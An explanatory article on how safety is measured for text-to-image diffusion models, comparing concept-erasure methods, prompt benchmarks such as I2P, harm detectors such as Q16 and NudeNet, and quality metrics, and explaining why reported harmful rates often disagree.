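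They also had Z-Image replace ten objects at once, such as bananas with apples and umbrellas with swords. In their tests, OPSD-Erase removed all ten and only slightly lowered the score on GenEval, a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 61.2 to 60.1. The ESD-style version did not fully remove any of the objects and lowered the score to 15.2.

The method takes more compute to train than the older ones because every round requires new sampling. Someone also has to choose the safe prompt, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement. "Dog" is an easy substitute for "cat", but it is much less obvious what a model should draw in place of hatred or harassment.

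## How is the safety of an image generator measured?

Figures such as OPSD-Erase's 0.5% come from an automatic test. Researchers collect prompts that tend to produce harmful pictures, run the generator on them and pass the resulting pictures to a detector. The harmful rate is the share of pictures that the detector flags. Studies that use different prompts, detectors or counting rules can report very different rates for the same model.

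### The I2P prompts

Many studies take their prompts from I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test a form of safety guidance. Gandikota and colleagues ran its 4,703 prompts for ESD, and the TRCE and OPSD-Erase results are based on 931 prompts from its sexual category.

The set has seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues described these with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying" and "drug use", and searched for each on Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. They kept the prompts that produced the top 250 images for each keyword and removed duplicates.

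Lexica matches the keyword to the picture, so the prompt may sound harmless. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic. This makes I2P a good test of harm that a word filter would miss, but a weaker test of direct requests for harmful content.

It also makes the category labels loose, since a prompt counts as "hate" if its picture turned up in a search for that word. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found many inconsistent labels when they reviewed the set by hand. They then generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people judge each one. The annotators found horror in 21% of the images, nudity in 16% and violence in 10%. They judged 41% harmful overall, so most of these "inappropriate" prompts gave acceptable pictures even without protection.

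With the same model and annotators, the rate was 23% on prompts from the message board 4chan and 76% on prompts that followed a fixed template. The 4chan prompts were by far the most toxic as text, but many were opinions that described nothing a model could draw.

To get prompts that work more reliably, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* more clearly, then dropped those that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. By their measure, 74% of the images from the remaining prompts were harmful, compared with 32% for I2P. However, this selection complicates comparisons between models. Stable Diffusion 3 was the riskiest of the eight generators they tested, and they concluded that stronger generators tend to be riskier. Part of that result may reflect that they kept the prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3.

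### Q16 and NudeNet

To detect all seven categories, Schramowski and colleagues combined two detectors. The first, Q16, checks whether CLIP's embedding of a picture is closer to a learned embedding for acceptable images or to one for unacceptable images. Its training data came from a study in which people in the United States rated pictures from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). Pictures with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate, so Q16 in effect predicts whether Americans would morally disapprove of a picture.

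Those pictures included very little nudity, and Q16 is poor at recognising it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore added NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. They counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet found exposed genitalia.

Q16 also raises false alarms. When Schramowski and colleagues used the strongest setting of their safety guidance, the two detectors still flagged 9% of images. The researchers assumed that most of these were harmless. If so, even a perfectly safe model would score about 9% on this test.

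Both detectors are still used on newer generators. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) and *SHIFT* (2026) apply them to transformer models.

### One model, several harmful rates

Studies differ on how harmful the unprotected model is, even when they use the same prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) and *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) both report Q16 results on I2P, which can be compared with the two rates from Schramowski and from Chen.

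| Study | Who or what judged the images | Harmful rate of unprotected Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Q16 or NudeNet | 39% |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1* | Q16 | 48.9% |
| *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* | Q16 | 30.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three people, by majority | 41.0% |

The two studies that used only Q16 differ by 18 percentage points. Different model versions, sampler settings or ways of averaging could explain this. Given this gap, it is safe to compare a protected model only with the baseline from the same study.

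NudeNet's settings vary too. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) copies the settings of earlier work to keep its comparisons fair, so it uses a confidence threshold of 0.45 in its main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.6 on FLUX.1-dev, and it counts exposed buttocks in only some tests. *SHIFT* also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as inappropriate, so it could flag a picture of someone barefoot on a beach.

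Studies also differ in whether they count images or prompts. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and reported the share of all images that were inappropriate. Zhang and colleagues generated two and counted the prompt as failed if either was harmful. If each image has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one of $k$ images is harmful is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

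At $p = 0.3$, this gives 51% for two images and 97% for ten. The real gap is smaller because images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, but the rate counted by prompt is never lower than the rate counted by image.

Some studies report only the improvement. Chen and colleagues use the "erasure proportion", which is the share of the original model's harmful images that a method removes. Cutting the rate of harmful images from 40% to 20% scores 50%, and so does cutting it from 4% to 2%. False alarms make this measure too pessimistic. When safety guidance cut the rate from 39% to 9%, the erasure proportion was 77%, but if the remaining 9% were all false alarms, the guidance had removed every harmful image.

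### How reliable are the detectors?

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight detectors on about 10,000 images that they had labelled themselves, roughly half of them AI-generated. They scored each detector by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful images the detector flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless images it flagged, and $FN$ the number of harmful images it missed. A perfect detector scores 1. Accuracy can mislead when harmful images are rare. NudeNet classified 81.8% of Chen and colleagues' images correctly, but only 16% of the images contained nudity, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 84% of the time, with an F1 of zero.

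Q16 and NudeNet together reached an F1 of 0.665 in Qu and colleagues' test. Q16 did fairly well on shocking images (0.784) but worse on hate (0.533) and self-harm (0.483). On hateful images, it scored 0.641 for real pictures but only 0.336 for AI-generated ones, which are the images it would have to classify when testing a generator.

Artistic style seems to be one reason detectors miss harmful images. Qu and colleagues turned photographs of nudity and violence into oil paintings and found that detectors generally recognised fewer of them as the style grew stronger. A safety method that makes pictures more painterly could therefore lower the measured rate of harmful images without removing any harmful content.

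People don't fully agree on which images are unsafe. Qu and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So some apparent detector errors probably reflect reasonable disagreement.

Li and colleagues tried to build a better detector, ImageGuard, by fine-tuning a vision-language model on most of their 68,000 labelled images. These are its F1 scores beside those of other models:

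| Detector | Their toxicity test | Their privacy test | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.779 | 0.875 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 0.356 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.429 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.358 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0.400 | 0.0 | 0.537 |

ImageGuard had an advantage in the first two columns. Li and colleagues made both the detector and the test, which required detectors to name the right category as well as recognise that an image was unsafe. A model that called a gory picture "disturbing" when the label was "violence" would get no credit, and only ImageGuard had trained on these labels. On the UnsafeBench images, its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13. The detector that Qu and colleagues trained scored 0.810 there, so it too did best on its makers' own test. The commercial models are from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

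ImageGuard still detects some kinds of toxic content poorly. Its F1 score was 0.930 for sexual content but 0.469 for humiliation, which often depends on the relationship between the people in a picture.

Zhang and colleagues simplify detection by giving a small vision-language model the harmful element each prompt should produce, such as a masked man looting a jewellery shop, and asking whether the image contains it. This detector was 91.8% accurate. But it checks only for the specified harm, so if a prompt about looting produced a nude figure and no robbery, the image would count as safe.

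*SPQR* drops Q16 because of the UnsafeBench results and uses LLaVA-Guard with NudeNet. The case for this replacement is weaker than it looks. Qu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-Guard, and the 0.537 that Li and colleagues measured for it on UnsafeBench is below the 0.665 for Q16 with NudeNet. (The second figure covers only the categories that those two detectors can handle, so the comparison is rough.)

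*SPQR* tested its new pair of detectors directly, with more encouraging results. Three people labelled 250 images as safe or unsafe, and the detectors scored a macro F1 (the average F1 over five categories) of 0.87 against the majority label. They did worst on violence, missing 17% of violent images. But the five categories were nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood, which are all fairly concrete. The test did not cover hate or harassment, and *SPQR* did not run Q16 on the same test.

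On average, the pair flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of unsafe ones. We can work out what errors of that size would do to a harmful rate. If the true rate is $r$, the detectors report

$$0.89\,r + 0.10\,(1 - r)$$

If 40% of images were harmful, the detector would report 41.6%, because missed images and false alarms nearly cancel. If only 1% were harmful, it would report 10.8%, and almost all of those would be false alarms. Error rates vary with the images being checked. Zheng and colleagues could not have reported nudity in only 0.5% of images if their detector had wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones. Still, detectors are generally better at showing that an unprotected model is unsafe than at ranking methods that have removed most of the harm.

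### Measuring social bias

Social bias shows only across many images, so its measure has to compare a whole set with a target.

Li and colleagues generate images from 236 neutral prompts of the form "a person who is/has ...". ImageGuard assigns each person one of two genders, four age groups and five racial groups. They then compare the shares $P(x)$ with equal shares, using the normalised KL divergence. The ordinary KL divergence of $P$ from a target distribution $Q$ is

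$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With $n$ groups and an equal target, $Q(x) = 1/n$. The divergence is then zero when all groups are equally common and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when every image shows the same group. Dividing by $\log n$ puts the score between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \frac{\sum_x P(x) \log P(x)}{\log n}$$

Suppose 100 images show 80 men and 20 women. With logarithms to base 2, $\log n = 1$ and

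$$D_{\text{norm}} = 1 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = 1 - 0.258 - 0.464 \approx 0.28$$

An even split scores 0, and 100 men score 1. The scale is far from linear, since a 60 to 40 split scores only 0.03. Li and colleagues report a gender score of 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, equivalent to a split of about 53 to 47. They report 0.339 for HunyuanDiT, a 2024 transformer model, equivalent to about 83 to 17.

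The score is the same whichever group is over-represented. It can also hide stereotypes if researchers pool different prompts, since 50 male doctors and 50 female nurses would together score 0. Small samples raise the score, so a balanced model would average about 0.08 on sets of ten images and less than 0.01 on sets of a hundred. Dividing by $\log n$ works only when the target gives every group an equal share. With the 75/25 age target that Shen and colleagues used, the maximum divergence would be $\log 4$ instead of $\log 2$.

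The labels may be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues compared ImageGuard's labels with those of human annotators on images from HunyuanDiT, again on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.841 for gender, 0.443 for age and 0.318 for race. ImageGuard's gender scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a modest difference in race scores between two models could come from ImageGuard's labeling errors.

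### FID and CLIPScore

Researchers also test whether the protected model still produces good images, because a generator that produced only grey noise would have a harmful rate of zero. They usually prompt the model with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The two standard measures are FID and CLIPScore.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

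$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $r$ stands for the reference set and $g$ for the generated set. The first term measures how far apart the features' averages are, and the second measures how differently the features vary. A lower score is better.

FID doesn't take the prompts into account. If a model drew a cat for "a red bus" and a bus for "a sleeping cat", swapping the two pictures would leave the score unchanged. FID also doesn't measure whether people would mind a change in the images. As Schramowski and colleagues strengthened their safety guidance, FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76, yet users judged the most strongly guided images equal to or better than the originals in about 64% of comparisons.

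FID also depends on the reference set, which often consists of real photographs. Zhang and colleagues list no FID for the unprotected model, which suggests that they used its images as the reference. In that case FID measures how much a method changed the output, so even a method that improved the pictures would get a worse score.

CLIPScore checks each image against its prompt. CLIP turns the image into an embedding $u$ and the prompt into an embedding $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

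$$\text{CLIPScore} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Many papers multiply the CLIP score by 100, which gives about 31 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher score is better, at least for harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, a lower score can be a sign of success, because the model may have left out the gore or other harmful content that the prompt requested. One method in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.286 on I2P but only from 0.320 to 0.319 on COCO, which is roughly what we would want.

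Because CLIPScore reduces the match to one number, it can miss wrong details, such as three dogs where the prompt asked for two. Tests such as TIFA check these details with separate questions. CLIPScore also doesn't measure image quality. When the prompts come from COCO, neither score would show that a model had lost the ability to draw a particular painter's style or an actor's face.

### What a low harmful rate can show

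If the detector flags many of the original model's images but few of the protected model's under identical settings, the method probably suppresses what the detector recognises, on prompts like those in the test. We need the quality scores to know how it does this. In *SPQR*, a method called EraseDiff scored 0.988 out of 1 for safety on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 0.050 for image quality and 0.593 for following prompts, the lowest of the eleven methods on both. Much of its safety score may come from the model no longer producing proper images of anything.

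Small differences between low rates are weak evidence that one method is safer than another. With one image for each of the 931 sexual prompts, OPSD-Erase's 0.5% would be about five images and TRCE's 1.3% about twelve, and chance could plausibly produce that gap. Even when the rate per image is low, a harmful image can be likely over many images. At 0.5%, someone who generated 200 images from similar prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful image, if the images were independent.

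A low rate on I2P is also weak evidence that a model can resist determined attackers, because the benchmark's prompts come from ordinary users of Stable Diffusion. RECE, for example, did well on I2P but failed against most attacks that used the model's weights to search for a prompt.

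## How do general methods score across kinds of harmful content?

Researchers developed most erasure methods on nudity, and most of the scores for ESD, UCE, RECE, TRCE and TEA come from sexual prompts. Three sets of experiments have since compared general methods on a wider range of content. All three show that a method can remove most images of one kind but few of another. Their results differ on which methods work best, probably in part because their detectors treat broken images differently.

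### Four methods on six kinds of toxic content

Li and colleagues applied ESD, UCE, MACE and SLD (Schramowski and colleagues' safety guidance) to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using each method's default settings. They ran every version on 1,787 toxic prompts, about 300 for each of six classes, and used their detector, ImageGuard, to classify the images. The table gives the percentage classified as safe.

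| Version | Sexual | Hate | Humiliation | Violence | Illegal activity | Disturbing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 39.1 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 78.6 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| ESD | 72.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 80.0 | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| SLD | 81.9 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 55.9 | 81.3 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| UCE | 77.1 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 82.0 | 65.9 | 71.1 |
| MACE | 89.9 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 79.9 |

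Every method reduced unsafe images in every class, but by very different amounts. The classes started with different rates of unsafe images, so the share removed is a fairer comparison. MACE removed 83% of the unsafe sexual images, 58% of the violent ones and 39% of the disturbing ones. ESD removed 55% of the sexual images and only 5% of the violent ones. The default settings may be better suited to removing sexual content, since Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD's safety mainly on nudity.

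Li and colleagues identify humiliation and violence as the weak spots. Illegal activity looks at least as bad, because no method removed more than 17% of the unsafe images there. All four methods scored between 80% and 82% safe, although they work in quite different ways. Either none of them affects pictures of crime, or most of the remaining images are false alarms that no safety method could remove. We can't determine which from the scores alone. The humiliation scores also warrant some caution because ImageGuard detects that class poorly.

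Li and colleagues scored the protected models only for safety, so we do not know how much of MACE's lead came from damaged pictures. They also tested the erasure methods only on toxic prompts. They ran the benchmark's social bias and privacy tests only on unprotected models, so it is unclear whether erasure would help with either.

### Nine methods on six risk categories

In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and included copyright and political content. An ordinary negative prompt, SLD and SAFREE guide sampling without changing the weights. UCE, RECE and SPEED calculate new weights directly. SafetyDPO, MACE and TRCE involve training.

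Each method was tested in three versions, one for the four toxic categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity), one for copyrighted content and one for political content. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of two images contained the specified harm. The CLIPScore and FID columns list scores for the toxic, copyright and political versions, in that order.

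| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Copyright | Political | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | – |
| Negative prompt | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 29.8 / 30.1 / 30.0 | 15.8 / 14.5 / 14.4 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 30.0 / 30.3 / 30.1 | 14.9 / 13.1 / 14.7 |
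| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 30.0 / 30.2 / 30.2 | 17.6 / 15.2 / 15.5 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 / 27.4 / 28.5 | 16.6 / 50.2 / 29.6 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | collapsed | collapsed | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 85.4 | 20.1 | 29.8 / 30.5 / 31.0 | 21.8 / 18.1 / 11.2 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | collapsed | collapsed | 30.0 | 15.8 |
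| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 28.1 | 0.5 | 25.1 / 23.9 / 25.7 | 36.5 / 41.9 / 31.1 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 30.5 / 30.4 / 30.8 | 12.1 / 22.5 / 11.1 |

Because of the separate set-ups, TRCE's scores of 3.2% for pornography, 15.7% for copyright and 5.9% for political content come from three different models. No single model was tested on all six categories, so the table doesn't show what a company should expect from one model protected against all of them.

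Some columns also cover only part of the category in their heading. The rates without a defence for pornographic, disturbing, copyrighted and political content exactly match the rates that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for a single subcategory of each: explicit pornography, terrifying content, cartoon characters and political figures. The defence test therefore seems to leave out logos, political metaphor and borderline sexual images.

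MACE has the lowest rate in four of the six columns, but it also damaged the model most in the toxic set-up, where CLIPScore fell from 31.0 to 25.1. This benchmark's detector checks only for the specified harm and counts an unrecognisable picture as safe, so MACE's low rates may partly reflect that damage. TRCE kept CLIPScore at 30.5 and nearly eliminated explicit pornography, but 40% of the prompts about illegal activity still produced harmful images.

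RECE and SafetyDPO produced unusable models in both the copyright and the political set-up. Zhang and colleagues call this training collapse but do not explain it. RECE may have collapsed because it repeats UCE's edit several times. A single round of UCE on copyrighted content already raised FID to 50.2, while more than half of the prompts still produced that content, so further rounds may have ruined the remaining image quality.

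SPEED cut the rate for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1% with no loss of CLIPScore, but the rate for cartoon characters rose slightly, from 82.6% to 85.4%. A prompt for a politician relies mostly on the name, whereas Zhang and colleagues' sample prompt for Elsa from *Frozen* also describes her as a blonde queen with icy powers, so a model can still draw her from the description after losing the name.

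With every method except TRCE, more prompts succeeded for pornography than for violence, and the three guidance methods barely reduced pornography. These results go against the usual view that sexual content is the easy case, and against Li and colleagues' results, where SLD did better on sexual images than on any other class that needed improvement.

### Nudity, violence and horror

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods and settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting one theme at a time. Text-based methods received four or five keywords per theme, such as "violence", "fight", "corpse", "weapons" and "blood". Methods that learn from pictures received 200 images per theme. A vision-language model judged whether each generated picture showed those keywords.

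The next table gives the methods' erasure proportions (the percentage of flagged images removed) on the I2P prompts. Three of the methods have not been described yet. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, SalUn finds and retrains the weights most involved in unsafe images, and SelfD learns a vector that represents the opposite of the unwanted concept.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
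|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Negative prompt | 83 | 95 | 74 |
| SalUn | 81 | 76 | 36 |
| SelfD | 73 | 61 | 36 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | 94 | 45 |
| MACE | 65 | 57 | −14 |
| UCE | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| ESD-u | 64 | 18 | 2 |
| Concept Ablation | 47 | 79 | 27 |
| ESD-x | 42 | 40 | 17 |
| SPM | 8 | 19 | 10 |

Horror was the hardest theme for every method that changes the weights except SPM, which had little effect on any theme. ESD-u, the version of ESD meant for nudity, removed 64% of nude images and 18% of violent ones. Similarly, ESD nearly failed on violence in Li and colleagues' test, though that test used different prompts and detectors.

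Guidance remained much more effective across the themes. Chen and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning methods depend on settings chosen for particular concepts. They tested each method with the settings recommended in its original paper, so a developer who tuned each one for horror might get better results.

Their attack test may also explain why guidance did so badly on pornography in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A negative prompt removed only 6% of nude images against Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, compared with 83% on I2P, though it still removed 51% of violent images against Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. Zhang and colleagues' pornography prompts are sexually explicit, and such prompts may simply have a stronger effect on the image than the guidance does. If so, stronger guidance should help, and SLD did remove 94% of nude images under attack at its strongest setting, compared with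 3% at its medium setting.

### Broken pictures and false alarms

MACE's score of −14% means the detector flagged more horror after training than before. When Chen and colleagues erased all three themes together, MACE removed only 34% of harmful images across four prompt sets, compared with 92% for the strongest SLD setting and 72% for a negative prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, MACE had beaten both SLD and the negative prompt in every category.

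One explanation is that the same ruined picture may count as a success in one benchmark and a failure in the other. MACE damaged the model in both studies, and after the combined erasure its CLIPScore was 16.4, while no other method fell below 23. A ruined picture usually lacks the masked robber or the sword that Zhang and colleagues' detector checks for, so it counts as safe. The other detector checks for "distorted face" and "disturbing", which could well describe a ruined picture. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same evaluation, reports that this detector can class images with unclear facial features as disturbing.

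The prompts also differ. Zhang and colleagues' rewritten prompts state the harm clearly, so a method that weakens particular words has more words to target in them than in I2P's prompts.

The published I2P percentages for horror fit whole numbers of images if the detector flagged 1,617 of the original model's pictures, but human annotators found horror in only about 970. By this estimate, people did not consider at least 40% of the flagged pictures horror, so a method could remove every truly horrifying image and still score only 60%. Horror is probably harder to erase than nudity, but by less than the table suggests.

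False alarms are a far worse problem for hateful content. The earlier version also covered hateful and political images, and its I2P scores for hate range from 87% for the strongest SLD setting to −10% for MACE. The same arithmetic implies that the detector flagged 351 pictures as hateful, while the annotators had labelled only about seven (0.15% of 4,703). Almost all of the range in scores therefore reflects how the methods treat false alarms, which makes it almost no evidence of how well the methods reduce hateful content.

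The political scores are more believable because the category consisted of four names (Trump, Hillary, Obama and Biden) and the detector's count on prompts from the Lexica gallery was close to the annotators' count. On those prompts, ESD-u removed 89% of the political images and MACE removed 96%, but both had almost no effect on horror images.

### Explicit and implicit prompts

A method that works by weakening words might fail when a prompt produces a harmful image without naming the harm. Chen and colleagues tested this in the earlier version by splitting the prompts that had produced unsafe images into explicit ones, which an automatic text classifier rated highly toxic, and implicit ones, whose toxicity it rated low or moderate.

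| Method | Removed, explicit prompts | Removed, implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 95% | 91% |
| SalUn | 83% | 70% |
| AdvUnlearn | 80% | 83% |
| Negative prompt | 73% | 68% |
| UCE | 57% | 54% |
| MACE | 57% | 66% |
| Concept Ablation | 51% | 41% |
| ESD-u | 47% | 37% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 29% | 30% |

Most methods did somewhat worse on implicit prompts, but the gap never exceeded 13 percentage points. MACE did better on implicit prompts, and the researchers think that training with image masks makes it depend less on the prompt's wording.

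However, all these percentages are too high. Forget-Me-Not, a method that weakens attention to a concept, removed 1% of harmful images when the researchers used all the prompts, but here it appears to remove about 30%. The researchers selected these images because people had called them unsafe. The detector presumably misses some of them regardless of the method, and each miss counts as an erasure. This selection may account for roughly 30 points of every score.

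The explicit group also comes mostly from one source, with about 375 of its roughly 460 images coming from prompts posted on 4chan. A politely worded request for an image of a robbery or a beheading would fall into the implicit group, even though it states the harm openly. The test therefore compares offensive with inoffensive wording more than it compares direct with indirect requests.

### Why some content is easier to suppress

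Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps explain the differences between themes. They used one keyword at a time as a negative prompt and checked how well it suppressed images from prompts about related keywords, with around 20 prompts for each.

| Negative prompt | Average removed across the theme's keywords | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | 85% | 60% | 100% |
| "violence" | 74% | 39% (blood) | 100% |
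| "horror" | 57% | 5% (human flesh) | 100% |

The single word "nudity" covers most of its theme, but no word covers horror that thoroughly. The best, "human flesh", removed 65% of images on average, and "horror" removed only 56% of the images from prompts about horror itself. Coverage can also be very uneven. For example, "weapons" removed every flagged image from prompts about weapons but none from prompts about fights.

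Most erasure methods start from a word or a short list and change what the model generates in response. This works well if the unwanted pictures have much in common. Images of nudity all show exposed skin and a few body parts, so the change that the word "nudity" makes to the noise prediction is presumably similar across them. A haunted house, an open wound and a twisted face share a mood but few visible features, so a direction that averages over all three may not match any of them closely.

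*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes narrow concepts, such as Snoopy or Van Gogh's style, from broad ones, such as violence or harassment. It represents a broad concept with several prototypes instead of one. With the prototypes for all seven I2P categories in a single bank, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest detection rate in every category, whereas the rates for earlier methods often varied widely across categories.

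Illegal activity and hate are also difficult to handle because the harm lies in the situation as a whole. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a jewellery shop robbery, the man, the mask and the shop are each acceptable on their own. Erasing the word "theft" leaves the rest of the description intact, and erasing the objects would ruin harmless pictures. Discrimination may give a method nothing visible to target, since Chen and colleagues found that a prompt about it might produce only a picture of a person.

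Political figures fit this account because one person's face is about as uniform as a visual concept can be. Cartoon characters fit it less clearly. Each character looks much the same from picture to picture, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the category combines many unrelated designs and that even one character can appear in many forms. A method has to learn each design separately.

Visual uniformity is only one factor. AdvUnlearn and Concept Ablation removed far more violence than nudity on I2P, and the guidance methods also did better on violence. How directly the prompt describes the content, which words the method targets and how its developers tuned it can all matter more than the type of content. A claim that a method "works on nudity but not on violence" is therefore specific to the set-up tested.

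### Newer models

The weaknesses on non-sexual content may matter more for newer generators, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often fails to draw such content in the first place. In Zhang and colleagues' test of unprotected models, 53% of prompts about illegal trade succeeded on version 1.4 and 92% on Stable Diffusion 3. For bloody content the rate rose from 68% to 93%. (Their selection of prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX exaggerates the rise.)

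The rate for explicit pornography fell instead, from 98% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 83% on Stable Diffusion 3, 71% on SDXL and 21% on PixArt. Yet PixArt still drew weapons and conflict for 93% of the relevant prompts. Zhang and colleagues infer that developers built in protection against pornography and neglected the other risks. Their evidence is indirect, consisting of these rates and of pictures that didn't match explicit requests, but we would expect this pattern if developers, like researchers, mostly worked on nudity.

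Benchmarks disagree on which unprotected models are safe. Li and colleagues found 82.6% of SDXL's images safe on their toxic prompts, a higher share than for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with MACE. Zhang and colleagues found SDXL slightly riskier than Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts may explain much of this difference, since Li and colleagues took theirs from public datasets without rewriting them for clarity.

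Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data that excluded most explicit images, yet Chen and colleagues found that it produced only about 2% fewer harmful images than version 1.4 across their four prompt sets.

Tests of erasure on newer models tend to cover fewer kinds of harm. In the 2025 evaluation, Chen and colleagues wrote that most methods still relied on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and were hard to transfer because of differences in architecture. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *GEM* and offer a method for flow-matching transformers such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It simultaneously trains the model towards a safe prompt and away from the unsafe one. On two subcategories from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, nudity and bloody gore, they report unsafe rates 17 and 15 percentage points lower than those of EraseFlow, the best earlier method. The gore result is useful evidence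 beyond nudity, but because gore is also a concrete visual target, it provides little evidence about theft or hate.

*Z-Erase* (2026) covers transformers that process text and images in a single stream. Its tests include unsafe content, celebrities, objects, styles and abstractions, and its results were particularly strong on "abstract and global concepts". This seems to contradict the findings on version 1.4, but the abstractions are a separate category from unsafe content, so the result may not carry over to horror or humiliation.

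Other recent tests cover fewer kinds of harm than they appear to. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses all 4,703 I2P prompts on FLUX.1-dev, including those about violence and self-harm, but measures unsafe content by counting the exposed body parts NudeNet detects. *GRACE* (2026), which extends its tests from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, also relies on NudeNet for sensitive content. With that detector, a violent image such as a beheading would count as safe if everyone in it was clothed.

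## What happens when several harms are suppressed at once?

Researchers often test a safety method on one kind of harm at a time, but a company needs a single generator that suppresses sexual, violent and hateful pictures at once. With safety guidance, listing every harm in one setting can protect much less well than listing only a few.

### How safety guidance steers a picture

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance combines. Besides the user's prompt $c$, it uses a text $h$ that describes unwanted content:

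$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma]$$

$$\gamma = \mu \odot [\epsilon_\theta(z_t, h) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the harmful text would pull the picture. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of that direction to subtract, separately for each number in the compressed picture:

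$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s\,|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, h)|) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, h) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

(The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the text describes a cap at 1.) Raising the threshold $\lambda$ applies the correction to more of the picture, and raising the scale $s$ brings more values up to the cap. SLD can also start correcting a few steps late so that the layout forms first, and a momentum term carries earlier corrections into later steps.

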